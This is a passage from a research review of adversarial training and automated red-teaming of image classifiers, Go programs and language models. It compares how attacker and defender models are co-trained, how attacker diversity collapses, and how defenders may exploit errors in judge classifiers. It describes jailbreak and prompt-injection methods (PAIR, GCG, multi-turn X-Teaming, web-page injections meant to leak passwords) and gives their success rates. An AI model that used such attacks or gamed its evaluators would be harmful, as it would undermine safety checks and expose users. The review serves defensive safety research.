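Wong and colleagues also certified small classifiers of handwritten digits. They calculated the exact share of test images that each classifier would label correctly under every change of up to 0.1 of each pixel's range. This share was 96.8% after one-step training and 96.7% after multi-step training. A defender can thus become provably robust by training on a weak attacker, if the attacks are varied enough. The calculation was too slow for larger changes or larger networks.

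The failed versions collapse suddenly, which Wong and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a run in which this happened around the 13th pass through the training data. Accuracy under a ten-step attack dropped sharply just as accuracy under the one-step attack used in training jumped, so a developer who tracked only the one-step attack would have seen an improvement.

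Wong and colleagues caught this with little compute. After each pass through the data, they ran a five-step attack on a single batch of training images and stopped training when accuracy fell. For the version that starts from the original image, this raised final accuracy under attack from 0% to 38.9%. The equivalent in co-training would be to test the defender with a stronger attacker that takes no part in training.

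*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) explains the collapse differently. It says the classifier learns to defeat the one-step attack by making its gradient, the direction the attack follows, useless for finding harmful changes. The two explanations are compatible, since this trick may work because the attacks are narrow. One later remedy keeps the gradients for original and attacked images similar during training, and its success fits the gradient explanation. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) reviews this and other remedies and concludes that they don't adequately explain the mechanism. Researchers still use resistance to catastrophic overfitting to compare training methods, as in *SORA* (2026).

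### Defences that hide their gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, directly tested the third cause, a spoiled learning signal. They examined nine defences for image classifiers from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradients that were missing, misleading or random. Some processed the image with an operation that has no usable gradient. Ordinary multi-step attacks failed because they had no reliable direction to follow, even though changes to the image that would fool the classifier still existed.

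The researchers kept each defence and its limit on image changes, and altered only how the attack estimated its direction. They replaced operations that had no gradient with smooth approximations and averaged over random operations. Tested on their own, six of the seven defences then had accuracies between 0% and 9%, and the seventh had 55%. Because the defences and limits were the same, the earlier robustness had come from the spoiled signal. Adversarial training with multi-step attacks, one of the other two defences, kept 47% accuracy.

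The way these defences were built hid their gradients, sometimes unintentionally, so the study doesn't show how often a defender learns to hide them during training. Catastrophic overfitting is a better example of a defender learning to do this.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs that a defence is hiding its gradients. For instance, one-step attacks may beat multi-step ones, or random guessing may find failures that the gradient-based attack misses. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence that shows none of these signs may still be hiding its gradients.

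An attacker trained by reinforcement learning doesn't need the defender's gradients, but a defender that refuses nearly everything the attacker currently tries can still remove the attacker's learning signal.

### Superhuman Go programs

Go avoids two difficulties of red-teaming. Its rules define a win exactly, so no judge can be mistaken, and the attacker can only make legal moves. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself, and idealised forms of such training provably reach a Nash equilibrium.

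In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attackers could see the network's output for any position but not its weights. The first attacker learned to trick KataGo into ending the game too early, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo chose moves without searching ahead. Training it took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. The researchers then added a rule against passing early, and this attacker lost all 1,000 games.

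A second attacker, trained against the patched program, lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. This attacker won 97% of games against the unpatched KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Amateurs can beat this attacker, so it won by exploiting one specific weakness rather than through general skill.

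KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the ring attacker won none of 50 games against a version searching 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further. Still using rings, it won 47% of games against the same version, even when that version searched 4,096 positions per move. Someone who had tested KataGo against only the old attacker would have thought the weakness was fixed.

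*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether more thorough training would help. KataGo's developer kept adding positions to the training data, but a newly trained ring attacker still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version searching 65,536 positions per move. The researchers also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the network's design was to blame. A ring attacker won 78% of games against that program at the same search level.

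Their third defence was a form of co-training. In each of nine rounds, the defender trained against the latest attacker until it stopped improving, and then the attacker trained against the new defender. Each defender quickly learned to beat the attacker it was training against in more than 95% of games at 256 positions per move. But the last attacker, trained with 26% of the defender's total training compute, won 42% of games against the last defender at 65,536 positions per move.

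Tseng and colleagues also trained a new attacker that had never played the earlier defenders. With less than 5% of the final defender's compute, it won 81% of games at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096. So the defence did increase the compute attacks needed.

The middle rounds give the best evidence in these studies that some attackers were undertrained. The attackers in rounds five, six and eight did poorly against their own defenders, so those defenders looked robust. The last attacker, trained for longer with the same method, beat all three defenders, even when they searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training. However, the last attacker had also practised against more defenders, which may explain part of its success.

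Training better attackers takes a lot of compute. In this experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders. The double-loop method from the linear-quadratic game would require even more.

The defender also contributed to the failure. All nine attackers used rings, which varied in size, position and the stones inside, but these variations matter little to a human player. A novice can learn the general defence from a short explanation, but KataGo seemed to learn each variation separately. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute. They therefore suggest finding ways to generate many more varied attacks with less compute, or training against populations of opponents.

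## Language-model experiments: attackers that stop exploring

Language-model attackers trained against a frozen defender tend to settle on a few kinds of attack, much as the Go attackers kept returning to rings. Rewarding only success is enough to cause this, and the attacks they abandon often still work. Several methods widen the search, but common diversity scores are poor measures of how many weaknesses an attacker has found. The best evidence that a wider search produces a more robust defender comes from a method that repeatedly removes the reward for old attacks.

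### How success narrows the search

Diversity collapse can happen in four steps:

1. The attacker writes a group of prompts, and the judge marks each one as a success or a failure.
2. Training makes the successful prompts, and others like them, more probable.
3. The next group contains more prompts of the successful kind, which therefore earns more of the reward and grows again.
4. Other kinds stop appearing in the groups. Training can't reinforce a prompt that the attacker never writes, even if it would succeed.

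In a simple model, a small advantage is enough to cause this. An attacker chooses between two kinds of attack with success rates $s_1$ and $s_2$, and each update multiplies the odds of choosing the first kind by $e^{\eta(s_1-s_2)}$, where $\eta$ is the step size. With $\eta=1$ and success rates of 60% and 50%, odds that start even reach 148 to 1 after 50 updates. The second kind then appears in about one group of 16 in ten. After 100 updates it appears in about one group in 1,400, although the defender still fails against it half the time.

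A KL penalty limits this growth. For the best penalised attacker, the odds are $e^{(s_1-s_2)/\beta}$ times their value under the reference model. The ten-point gap multiplies the odds by only 2.7 when $\beta=0.1$, but by about 485 million when $\beta=0.005$. However, *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* found that raising $\beta$ made attacks more varied but less successful, because the attacker stayed close to a reference model that was not good at red-teaming.

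To find the source of the collapse, Tava (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker with $\beta=0.005$ and rewarded it only for success in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. One run kept the defender frozen, and two others updated it after every second attacker update. The next table gives the attacks' spread, which is the average distance between the embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) of attacks on the same harmful request. The untrained attacker's spread is 1.

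| Run | Spread after 12 updates | Spread after 24 updates | Attack success rate after 24 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen defender | 0.50 | 0.52 | 67% |
| Co-trained | 0.89 | 0.55 | 84% |
| Co-trained, half the attacker's learning rate | 1.00 | 0.71 | 53% |

The attacker facing the frozen defender narrowed first, so the collapse doesn't require an adaptive defender. In that run, the most common four-word opening accounted for 26% of attacks at the first update and 80–92% over the last four updates. Late in training, attacks with that opening succeeded 60% of the time, and the others, which the attacker had largely stopped using, still succeeded 47% of the time.

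Tava also re-examined three earlier runs and found that, at all 72 updates, the successful attacks were more alike than the full set of attacks. Reinforcing the successful attacks would therefore make the next set less varied. But Tava didn't measure whether each update made particular successful attacks more probable. In the earlier runs, attack types that were overrepresented among the successes didn't reliably become more common at the next update. Each condition had only one run, and the frozen and co-trained runs already differed before the first defender update.

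### Persistent excitation

Control engineers face a similar problem when they have to learn a system's equations from data. They can learn the system's response only in directions in which its inputs have varied, so these methods assume persistent excitation, meaning that the inputs vary enough in every direction.

The scalar system from the linear-quadratic game shows what happens without it. If the controller always plays $u=-Kx$ and the attacker always plays $w=-Lx$, then

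$$x_{t+1}=(A-BK-CL)\,x_t,$$

and a recording of the system reveals only the number in brackets. At the equilibrium strategies, this number is 0.36. A different system, with a disturbance twice as strong ($C=-0.30$) and $A=2.57$, would produce the same recording. The controller's gain is 1.08 in the original system but 1.85 in the other, which is above the allowed 1.44. No amount of this data can tell an engineer whether the controller is robust.

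Cui and colleagues must rule this out for the version of their algorithm that learns from data. Let $z_t$ be the vector of state, command and disturbance. Their Assumption 4 requires that the average of $z_tz_t^\top$ and a similar matrix built from products of the entries of $z_t$ both be invertible. In the example, $z_t$ is always a multiple of the same vector, so the condition fails. Cui and colleagues meet the condition by adding random noise to both players' inputs. If the attacker adds a known random push $\xi$ to $w$, the next state moves by an extra $C\xi$, which reveals $C$.

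The parallel with red-teaming holds in one important respect, which is that a narrowed attacker would get the same results whether the defender resists every other attack or fails against all of them. Cui and colleagues collect their data with separate exploratory strategies, so the data stay varied while the trained strategies converge. In ordinary red-teaming, however, the attacker being trained writes the prompts, so the data narrow as the attacker does.

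The parallel fails because text doesn't vary along a finite set of directions. In the scalar example, $z_t$ has three entries, so inputs that make it vary in three independent directions are enough to determine $A$, $B$ and $C$, and the equations then predict the response to any other input. An engineer can check whether the data meet this condition. Developers have no comparable check for when to stop testing a language model, because its responses to any number of attacks don't determine its response to the next one.

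Random noise is also a weak way to explore text, since it mostly produces rewordings or gibberish. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* tested an entropy bonus, which rewards the attacker for being less predictable. The bonus slightly increased the distance between embeddings but didn't reduce the overlap in wording. Sampling words more randomly helped, but much less than rewarding novelty directly.

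### Rewarding novelty

The novelty rewards in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* compare each new prompt with all the attacker's earlier prompts, one by word sequences and the other by embeddings. Against two instruction-following models, an attacker with these rewards found more varied and more successful attacks than an attacker rewarded for success alone.

The same method found 196 prompts to which Llama 2 7B Chat gave responses that a classifier rated toxic, although the model had scored 0% on an earlier toxicity test. The examples printed in the paper weaken this result, because they are harmless questions with confused but polite replies that the classifier rated 51–94% likely to be toxic. In these cases, the search for novelty seems to have found errors in the classifier.

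Novelty rewards can also be unreliable in training. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that rewards based on past prompts encourage diversity at first but become less effective as training continues. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) rewarded successful attacks for differing from a reference set. This slightly lowered attack success in the domains used for training and raised it in others. But training collapsed completely with some settings, including those that had worked best without this reward.

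*CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives diversity rewards only to attacks that are already effective enough, so its attacker can't earn them with attacks that are novel but ineffective. One reward favours strategies that are rare among the attacker's current attempts, and another favours new content within a strategy. Given ten attempts per request, the attacker succeeded on 98.8% of the requests in a standard benchmark against Llama 3.1 8B, the model it trained against, and on 71.0% against Claude Opus 4.6, which it had never faced in training.

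### Choosing the goal before the attack

Another approach chooses the attacker's topic for it. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) first used a language model to produce thousands of goals, each with its own test for success. They then trained an attacker to find an attack for each goal. In the full version, the attacker makes several attempts at each goal and gets a higher reward if the attempts differ in style. They compared this approach with others by attacking GPT-4 Turbo. A higher diversity score means that the attacks' embeddings are less similar.

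| Method | Diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting without training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Reward for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Novelty bonus | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Separate goals | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Separate goals, several attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| Separate goals, several attempts, style reward | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

Success here means that a general moderation classifier flagged the response. When measured by a test specific to each goal, the single-attempt version succeeded only 15% of the time and the multi-attempt versions 3%. The attackers had mostly searched for any response the classifier would flag, whatever their assigned goal.

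This problem didn't arise with prompt injections, where the goal's own test was the only measure of success. The full version succeeded in 35% of those attempts, compared with 2% for prompting without training. Separating the goal from the attack therefore seems to work best when the attacker can't earn a reward without meeting the goal.

### Sampling attacks in proportion to reward

An attacker that only maximises reward has no reason to keep its second-best attack. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, instead learns to produce each outcome with a probability proportional to its reward. In red-teaming, the target is the distribution $Q^*$ of the best KL-penalised attacker. As Yun and colleagues describe it, training minimises

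$$\Big(\log Q(x)+\log Z-\log\big[P(x)\,e^{H(x)/\beta}\big]\Big)^2,$$

where $Z$ is a learned estimate of the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The loss is zero on every prompt only when $Q=Q^*$. Training can also use stored prompts, so the attacker can keep learning from successes it no longer produces.

In practice, GFlowNet attackers still narrow their range of attacks. Yun and colleagues give examples from one that kept writing variants of the same privacy violation. *DiveR-CT* points out that matching probabilities to rewards gives the attacker no incentive to look for new kinds of attack. *Stable-GFlowNet* links the narrowing to unstable training, which noisy rewards make worse. It avoids estimating $Z$ by comparing pairs of prompts, since $Z$ cancels when one prompt's equation is subtracted from the other's. Even a perfectly trained attacker would almost never sample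 failures that are much rarer than $e^{-1/\beta}$ under the reference model.

### Removing the reward for old attacks

Yun and colleagues regularly train the defender to refuse the attacks found so far, so that those attacks stop working. They then reset the attacker to its starting weights and resume the search. At the end, they train the final defender on the attacks from all rounds. This took only 6% more computation than a GFlowNet alone.

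They then tested each method's attacker on the other method's defender. The new method's attacker succeeded 31.28% of the time against the defender trained on ordinary GFlowNet attacks. In the reverse test, the ordinary GFlowNet attacker succeeded 0.07% of the time.

In Tava's experiment, by contrast, updating the defender only delayed the collapse, likely in part because the old attacks kept working. Each defender update used at most 96 training pairs, and by the last four updates the attacker succeeded in 57–65% of its attempts against the current defender. Tava's attacker also kept its weights, while Yun and colleagues reset their attacker's.

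The paper *diversity seeking techniques for red teaming large language model* blocks the reward for prompts the attacker has already found. This avoids retraining the defender, but an attacker might get around it by rewording an old prompt. The paper's other technique trains two attackers together and uses the KL divergence between them to make them differ.

### What diversity scores measure

The distance between embeddings, the most common measure of diversity, depends more on an attack's topic than on its method. In one of Song and colleagues' comparisons, prompts with the same harmful request and the same strategy had an average similarity of 0.72. Changing the strategy lowered this to 0.65, while changing the request lowered it to 0.35. An attacker that applies one trick to many topics can therefore look diverse. Song and colleagues, like Beutel and colleagues, remove topic information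 before measuring distance.

Attack length also affects the score. In the three co-trained runs of *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, the spread ended at 0.61–0.63 of its starting value, but at 0.68–0.72 when only attacks of similar length were compared. Attackers can exploit this kind of weakness. Beutel and colleagues had to penalise long attacks because attackers could easily increase diversity by adding arbitrary text.

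Other measures can miss a collapse. Tava found that overlap in wording barely changed while the spread of embeddings fell by almost half. Counting clusters of similar attacks requires a similarity cutoff, and rewordings of one template can fall on either side of it. At the end of the three co-trained runs, only 13–21% of attacks counted as near-duplicates at a cutoff of 0.95.

Measuring diversity by category coverage can also give a different result from measuring it by distance. The three runs lost nearly the same share of their spread, but the most common type of attack made up 79% of successes in one run and 32% in another. In one run, the mix of types became more even while attacks of the same type became more alike. People may also judge diversity differently from the scores. Attacks from a model that Beutel and colleagues trained with a novelty bonus had four times the diversity score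 of attacks from a model trained only for success, but they looked fairly uniform to a human reader.

### Does more diversity make the defender safer?

Song and colleagues come closer to counting failures. They counted the distinct strategies with which each attacker succeeded, using a detailed list of strategies that was not used in training. Across three frontier models, their attacker succeeded with 1.6 to 2.0 times as many strategies as the best alternative. This is better evidence than a distance score, but different strategies can exploit the same weakness, so one fix may stop several of them.

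To measure the effect on defenders, Yun and colleagues trained four small models on each method's attacks, then tested them against attackers from several methods.

| Source of the attacks used in training | Attacks resisted, average |
|---|---|
| No safety training | 39.6% |
| Reward for success only | 81.5% |
| Novelty bonus | 82.9% |
| GFlowNet | 91.0% |
| GFlowNet with defender retraining and attacker resets | 99.7% |

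The novelty bonus did only 1.4 percentage points better than rewarding success alone, which is less than the roughly 3-point uncertainty in each average. The two methods also used different training algorithms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the bonus's effect. The last two rows are easier to interpret because they differ only in the retraining and resets. That procedure finds more varied attacks, but it also forces the attacker to find harder ones, and either could explain the improvement.

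The 99.7% result also doesn't show how the defender would fare against a new attacker trained against it. In Go, such attackers beat defenders that had resisted all earlier attackers. To isolate the effect of diversity, researchers could train defenders on sets of attacks that match in size and difficulty but differ in variety, then train a new attacker against each defender.

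## Language-model experiments: attacker and defender trained together

Co-trained defenders resist known attacks much better than the models they started from, but how much of this comes from training the attacker is less clear. Two studies found that training the attacker lowered attack success. A third found that it raised attack success but made the defender less likely to refuse harmless requests. The only study that directly compared training the attacker with the choice of judge and weight averaging found that the other two mattered more.

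Co-training is also still the exception. According to *PIPETTE* (2026), the common practice for prompt injection in industry and research is to run an automated red-teamer against the starting model, then train that model on the injections the red-teamer found.

### One network or two

In Self-RedTeam, one network plays both attacker and defender. Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. Four had already had safety training, and the fifth was a Llama model with its refusals removed. Because the two roles pull the same weights in opposite directions, the method normalises the training signal separately for each role, which they found critical. They also mixed in ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own earlier answers, because training on the game alone made the model worse at conversation.

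Self-RedTeam's attacks were 17.8% more diverse, measured by embeddings, than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. The difference was larger when the attacks were sorted into 35 known tactics. That attacker used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30% of Self-RedTeam's.

The paper reports that training cut attack success by up to 95% on models that already had safety training. The 95% figure is for undisguised harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, where attack success fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. On the disguised harmful requests in WildJailbreak, a widely used benchmark, attack success against the same model fell from 67.5% to 21.4%, a cut of 68%. Against the three Qwen models, attack success on WildJailbreak fell by between 38% and 50%.

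AdvGame, the system in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, uses separate networks for the attacker and defender and updates both at every step. The paper argues that being able to write harmful attacks when prompted makes a model unsafe to deploy as a defender. AdvGame's judge compares two outputs and picks the better one, and training makes that output more likely relative to the other. The prompts and responses used in training come from copies of the two networks whose weights are running averages of the original networks' weights.

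With Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame cut attack success on WildJailbreak from 69.6% to 8.5%. In the same test, attacks on the published Self-RedTeam model succeeded 41.1% of the time. The Llama version had more serious side effects. Attack success fell from 58.6% to 6.4%, but the defender answered 69.9% of harmless requests that resemble attacks, down from 98.8%. Jailbreaks from the Do Anything Now (DAN) collection still succeeded 42.0% of the time, compared with 32.3% for Self-RedTeam.

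*MAGIC* also uses two networks but trains them in alternating phases. A safety-trained model mostly refuses to write attacks, so the attacker first learns from examples of 20 rewriting strategies, each with written-out reasoning. During the game, it combined strategies in ways that did not appear in the examples. The paper acknowledges that the attacker's exploration depends heavily on this initial training.

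Both phases of *MAGIC* use GRPO, the algorithm that scores each attempt relative to others in its group. AdvGame had tried GRPO too, but its learning curves were erratic and attack success on WildJailbreak ended at 22.3%. *Learning to Attack and Defend* then presented AdvGRPO, a stable version with three additions. It trains the attacker alone first, alternates between the players every ten steps, and normalises each part of the reward before adding the parts together, so that none dominates. Training stayed stable when the researchers removed any one of these additions, so the experiment doesn't show which of them made it stable. A better judge may also have helped, since AdvGRPO used GPT-4.1 and AdvGame used a much smaller open model.

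Nobody has isolated the effect of using separate networks. The closest comparison is between Self-RedTeam, which scored 41.1% on WildJailbreak, and AdvGame's GRPO version, which scored 22.3%. The two systems also differ in the attacker's reward and the judge, so separate networks may account for only part of the gap.

### Does training the attacker help?

Three of the studies compare co-training with a version in which the attacks don't adapt. The table gives attack success on WildJailbreak.

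| System | Attacks in the non-adaptive version | Non-adaptive | Co-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, 14B | A fixed set of prompts | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| AdvGame, 7B | An attacker trained only to use the right format | 16.6% | 8.5% |
| MAGIC, 7B | A frozen attacker that had learned the 20 strategies | 12.7% | 19.8% |

In *MAGIC*, training the attacker along with the defender let more attacks succeed but reduced needless refusals. The defender trained against a frozen attacker answered 81.2% of the harmless questions in XSTest, a benchmark of requests that merely sound dangerous, while the co-trained defender answered 94.5%. A defender trained on plain harmful requests with no attacker also had an attack success rate of 12.7%, but it answered only half of the harmless requests written to look like attacks.

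This makes AdvGame's comparison harder to interpret. Instruction following and chat quality were about the same with the fixed and trained attackers, but neither test measures needless refusals. The two versions also scored almost the same on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests (5.1% and 4.7%).

Self-RedTeam's advantage was largest on WildJailbreak, which also supplied its training seeds. On three other sets of disguised requests, co-training lowered attack success by at most about 4 percentage points, and on the DAN jailbreaks it made no difference. The defender trained on fixed prompts quickly became almost perfect against them during training, overfitting to its attacker much as the robots and image classifiers did.

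Chance may explain part of these gaps. *Learning to Attack and Defend* repeated each version of its training with three random seeds. The full method averaged 21.8% on WildJailbreak with a standard deviation of 5.4 points, so two single runs could easily differ by as much as AdvGame's 8-point gap with no change in method.

The same paper gives better evidence that the attacker's strength matters. When the attacker had no head start, average attack success on the finished defender rose to 32.1%, and the standard deviation tripled to 16.9 points. The researchers say the defender dominates such runs because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new ones. This fits the theoretical point that a defender learns nothing from an attacker whose prompts all fail. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter attacker with a 14-billion-parameter one lowered attack success from 31.7% to 21.2%. But the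 defender also answered fewer of the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, 88.8% instead of 95.6%, so some of the gain may come from the defender being more cautious overall.

### The judge and weight averaging

AdvGame's comparison of its own variants, all based on Qwen2.5-7B, suggests that two other choices matter more than training the attacker.

| Version of AdvGame | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
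|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores one response at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No weight averaging | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

With the judge that scored single responses, both players' rewards looked better during training, even though the finished defender was worse. The two judges' rewards aren't directly comparable, but this is what we would expect if the players had learned to exploit errors in the scores. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* gives this explanation and adds that a better reward design might reduce the problem. The other systems' results support that suggestion. *MAGIC* and AdvGRPO both score single responses, one with a purpose-built safety classifier and the other with GPT-4.1 and a detailed rubric, and both reached about 20% on WildJailbreak.

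Weight averaging made the biggest difference. AdvGame uses a decay rate of 0.95, which usually means that at each step the averaged copy keeps 95% of its old weights and takes 5% from the current network, so it reflects roughly the last 20 steps. (The paper's formula reverses these percentages, which would leave almost no averaging.) Each player therefore trains on games between slow-moving copies and can't react fully to its opponent's latest change.

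Averaging can reduce cycling in simple games, which gives a theoretical reason to expect it to help here. For neural networks, though, averaging weights is a reasonable substitute for choosing a past model at random only if successive networks are similar enough that the averaged network behaves like them. The paper's explanation is that a model training on its latest outputs overfits to recent changes. Rewards were lower without averaging, which fits both explanations, and the study doesn't establish whether the players were cycling.

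### Attacks of other kinds

An attacker trained with a KL penalty doesn't train the defender against improbable text, so the theory predicts that the defender's robustness will carry over poorly to attacks that use such text. Two of the papers can be used to check this prediction because they report results for both PAIR and GCG. PAIR uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite a readable prompt, while GCG uses the defender's gradients to build text that needn't be readable.

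| Defender | Tested by | PAIR, before and after | GCG, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGame, Qwen 7B | AdvGame | 45.0% → 7.2% | 61.6% → 25.3% |
| AdvGame, Llama 8B | AdvGame | 42.5% → 9.1% | 42.8% → 24.4% |
| Self-RedTeam, Qwen 7B | AdvGame | 45.0% → 37.2% | 61.6% → 23.4% |
| MAGIC, Qwen 7B | MAGIC | 44.4% → 25.3% | 43.9% → 11.3% |

AdvGame fits the prediction. On Qwen, it cut PAIR's success by 84% but GCG's by only 59%.

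The other two systems, Self-RedTeam and *MAGIC*, show the opposite pattern, although they also train on readable attacks with a KL penalty. Self-RedTeam cut GCG's success by 62% and PAIR's by 17%, and *MAGIC* cut them by 74% and 43%. Self-RedTeam did slightly better against GCG than AdvGame did. One possible reason is that GCG is only an approximate attacker. It searches for text that raises the probability of a chosen response, and fine-tuning may disrupt that search without removing the weakness, as happened with image classifiers whose gradients were obscured. AdvGame's tests ran GCG with its default settings. Testing whether these defenders are really more robust to improbable text would require tuning the attack to each of them.

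Longer conversations are a harder test for all of them, and an attacker with several turns and several strategies still gets most harmful requests answered. X-Teaming plans an attack over several turns and adjusts it to the defender's replies. Self-RedTeam's training lowered X-Teaming's success rate only from 88% to 80% on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 76% to 66% on the 14-billion-parameter one. *MAGIC* reports a fall from 94.9% to 85.4%, counting an attack as successful if any of ten strategies worked on a harmful request.

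### Training against past attackers

A defender that trains only against the latest attacker may lose its resistance to earlier ones, which lets the attacker return to an old strategy. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with ARLAS, a system that trains a web-browsing agent against all earlier versions of the attacker, choosing one at random for each practice task. The attacker trains only against the latest agent, so it has to find attacks that still work.

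The agent holds invented private data, such as a password, and the attacker adds text to web pages to make the agent leak it. A program checks for leaks by searching the agent's tool calls for the data. This leaves no judge model to fool, but the search would miss a password that the agent had rewritten in another form. The paper calls the game zero-sum, but both players lose a point if the agent fails its task without leaking the data, so the attacker gains nothing from disruption alone. AdvGame's reward addresses the same concern.

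Wang and colleagues tested each method's final agent against every method's final attacker on new browsing tasks. The agent trained against the population leaked the least data whichever attacker it faced. This test provides stronger evidence than testing each agent only against its own method's attacker, but like the swap test with simulated robots, it doesn't include an attacker trained against the finished agent.

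The advantage mostly disappeared on AgentDojo, a benchmark with different tasks and attacks. Attacks succeeded 6.3% of the time against the original Gemma 3 12B model, 5.4% after ARLAS training, and 6.6% after the same training without the population. An adapted version of SPAG, an earlier self-play method without a population, also reached 5.4%, although Wang and colleagues conclude that the population is critical.

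ARLAS is also a rare example of a contest that had not settled when training stopped after 15 iterations. When the researchers paired agents and attackers from the same stage of training, attack success rose from stage to stage, so the attacker was still improving faster than the agent at the end. They also report that attacks became steadily more diverse, but their measure pools attacks from all versions of the attacker up to that point. It can rise because the versions differ from one another, even if each one produces a narrow range of attacks.

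Most of this work covers either chat or prompt injection on the web. *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) extends co-training to a wider range of tool-using tasks and attack types. Its attacker constructs whole tasks that expose weaknesses in the defender's use of tools. The paper reports that the defender became more robust and kept its general abilities.

### Different judges, different baselines

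Four of the papers report attack success rates on WildJailbreak for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before attacker-defender training. These rates differ by up to 17 percentage points.

| System | Judge in the test | Untrained model | After co-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | WildGuard | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | The benchmark's recommended classifier | 85.9% | 21.2% |
| MAGIC | Qwen3Guard | 70.1% | 19.8% |
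| AdvGame | GPT-4o | 69.6% | 8.5% |

The systems therefore shouldn't be ranked by the last column. *Learning to Attack and Defend* lists its own results alongside figures for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame from the AdvGame paper, although the untrained model scored 85.9% in one set of tests and 69.6% in the other. AdvGame is probably more robust than AdvGRPO on this benchmark, since its score fell further from its own baseline. But AdvGame, like Self-RedTeam and *MAGIC*, trained on harmful requests from WildJailbreak, while AdvGRPO used a different collection, so some of AdvGame's lead may come from training on requests similar to those in the test.

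The same problem affects tests with adaptive attacks. Liu and colleagues report that PAIR succeeded 18.5% of the time against their 7-billion-parameter Qwen defender. PAIR's success rate against the published model was 37.2% in the AdvGame paper and 31.9% in *MAGIC*.

Self-RedTeam and *MAGIC* also each use one classifier both to reward the defender and to score most of its benchmark results, so a defender that learned to fool the classifier would look safe. Self-RedTeam reports three kinds of evidence against this. Training with Qwen3Guard and testing with WildGuard gave better results on 8 of 11 measures than using WildGuard for both. Results also improved on adaptive attacks scored by separate judges, and on several benchmarks with their own labels. *MAGIC* likewise reports gains on adaptive attacks scored by GPT-4o.

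These checks make it unlikely that the defenders merely learned one classifier's quirks. They protect less well against errors that most judges share, such as passing a harmful answer because it opens with a warning. None of these papers includes, in its main results, the kind of human check that shrank *MART*'s reported improvement.

### How far are the attackers from a best response?

The theory's guarantees depend on how far the attacker falls short of a best response, which Self-RedTeam, AdvGame, AdvGRPO, *MAGIC* and ARLAS don't measure.

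Some of the papers infer an equilibrium from the way training levels off. *MAGIC* paired attackers and defenders from different stages and found that attackers improved early on, then had difficulty improving further as the defender adapted. It describes this as the game reaching an equilibrium. AdvGRPO's rewards similarly stopped fluctuating after about 500 steps. An attacker that had got stuck, as several of the Go attackers did, would produce the same curves.

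AdvGame's results give a rough lower bound on how far its co-trained attacker fell short of a best response. Given ten attempts at each harmful request in HarmBench's test set, the attacker succeeded on 11.3% of the requests against the finished Qwen defender. GCG succeeded on 25.3%, so the shortfall was at least 14 percentage points. On Llama, it was at least 14.7 points. These bounds apply only if the allowed attacks include unreadable text, which GCG produces. Among readable attacks, PAIR and a related search method called TAP did no better than the co-trained attacker on Qwen. Those results give no evidence of a shortfall, but they don't rule one out.

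The earliest of these systems came closest to measuring the distance from equilibrium. In *Red Teaming Game*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) used a version of double oracle with 3-billion-parameter models and conversations of up to three turns. Each round added one new attacker and one new defender to the population. They defined exploitability as the total that both sides could gain by switching to best responses, and reported that it fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 over 15 rounds.

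In theory, a value of zero would mean an exact equilibrium. But Ma and colleagues approximated the best responses with reinforcement learning, so 0.8 is only a lower limit on the true value. The measured value can fall because the players are approaching an equilibrium or because training has become worse at finding improvements. The second explanation is a real concern because the attackers' range of meanings within a conversation narrowed somewhat over the rounds, although Ma and colleagues attribute this to the constraints of the conversation. The 0.8 is also in the units of a learned cost model, so it doesn't translate into a rate of harmful responses.

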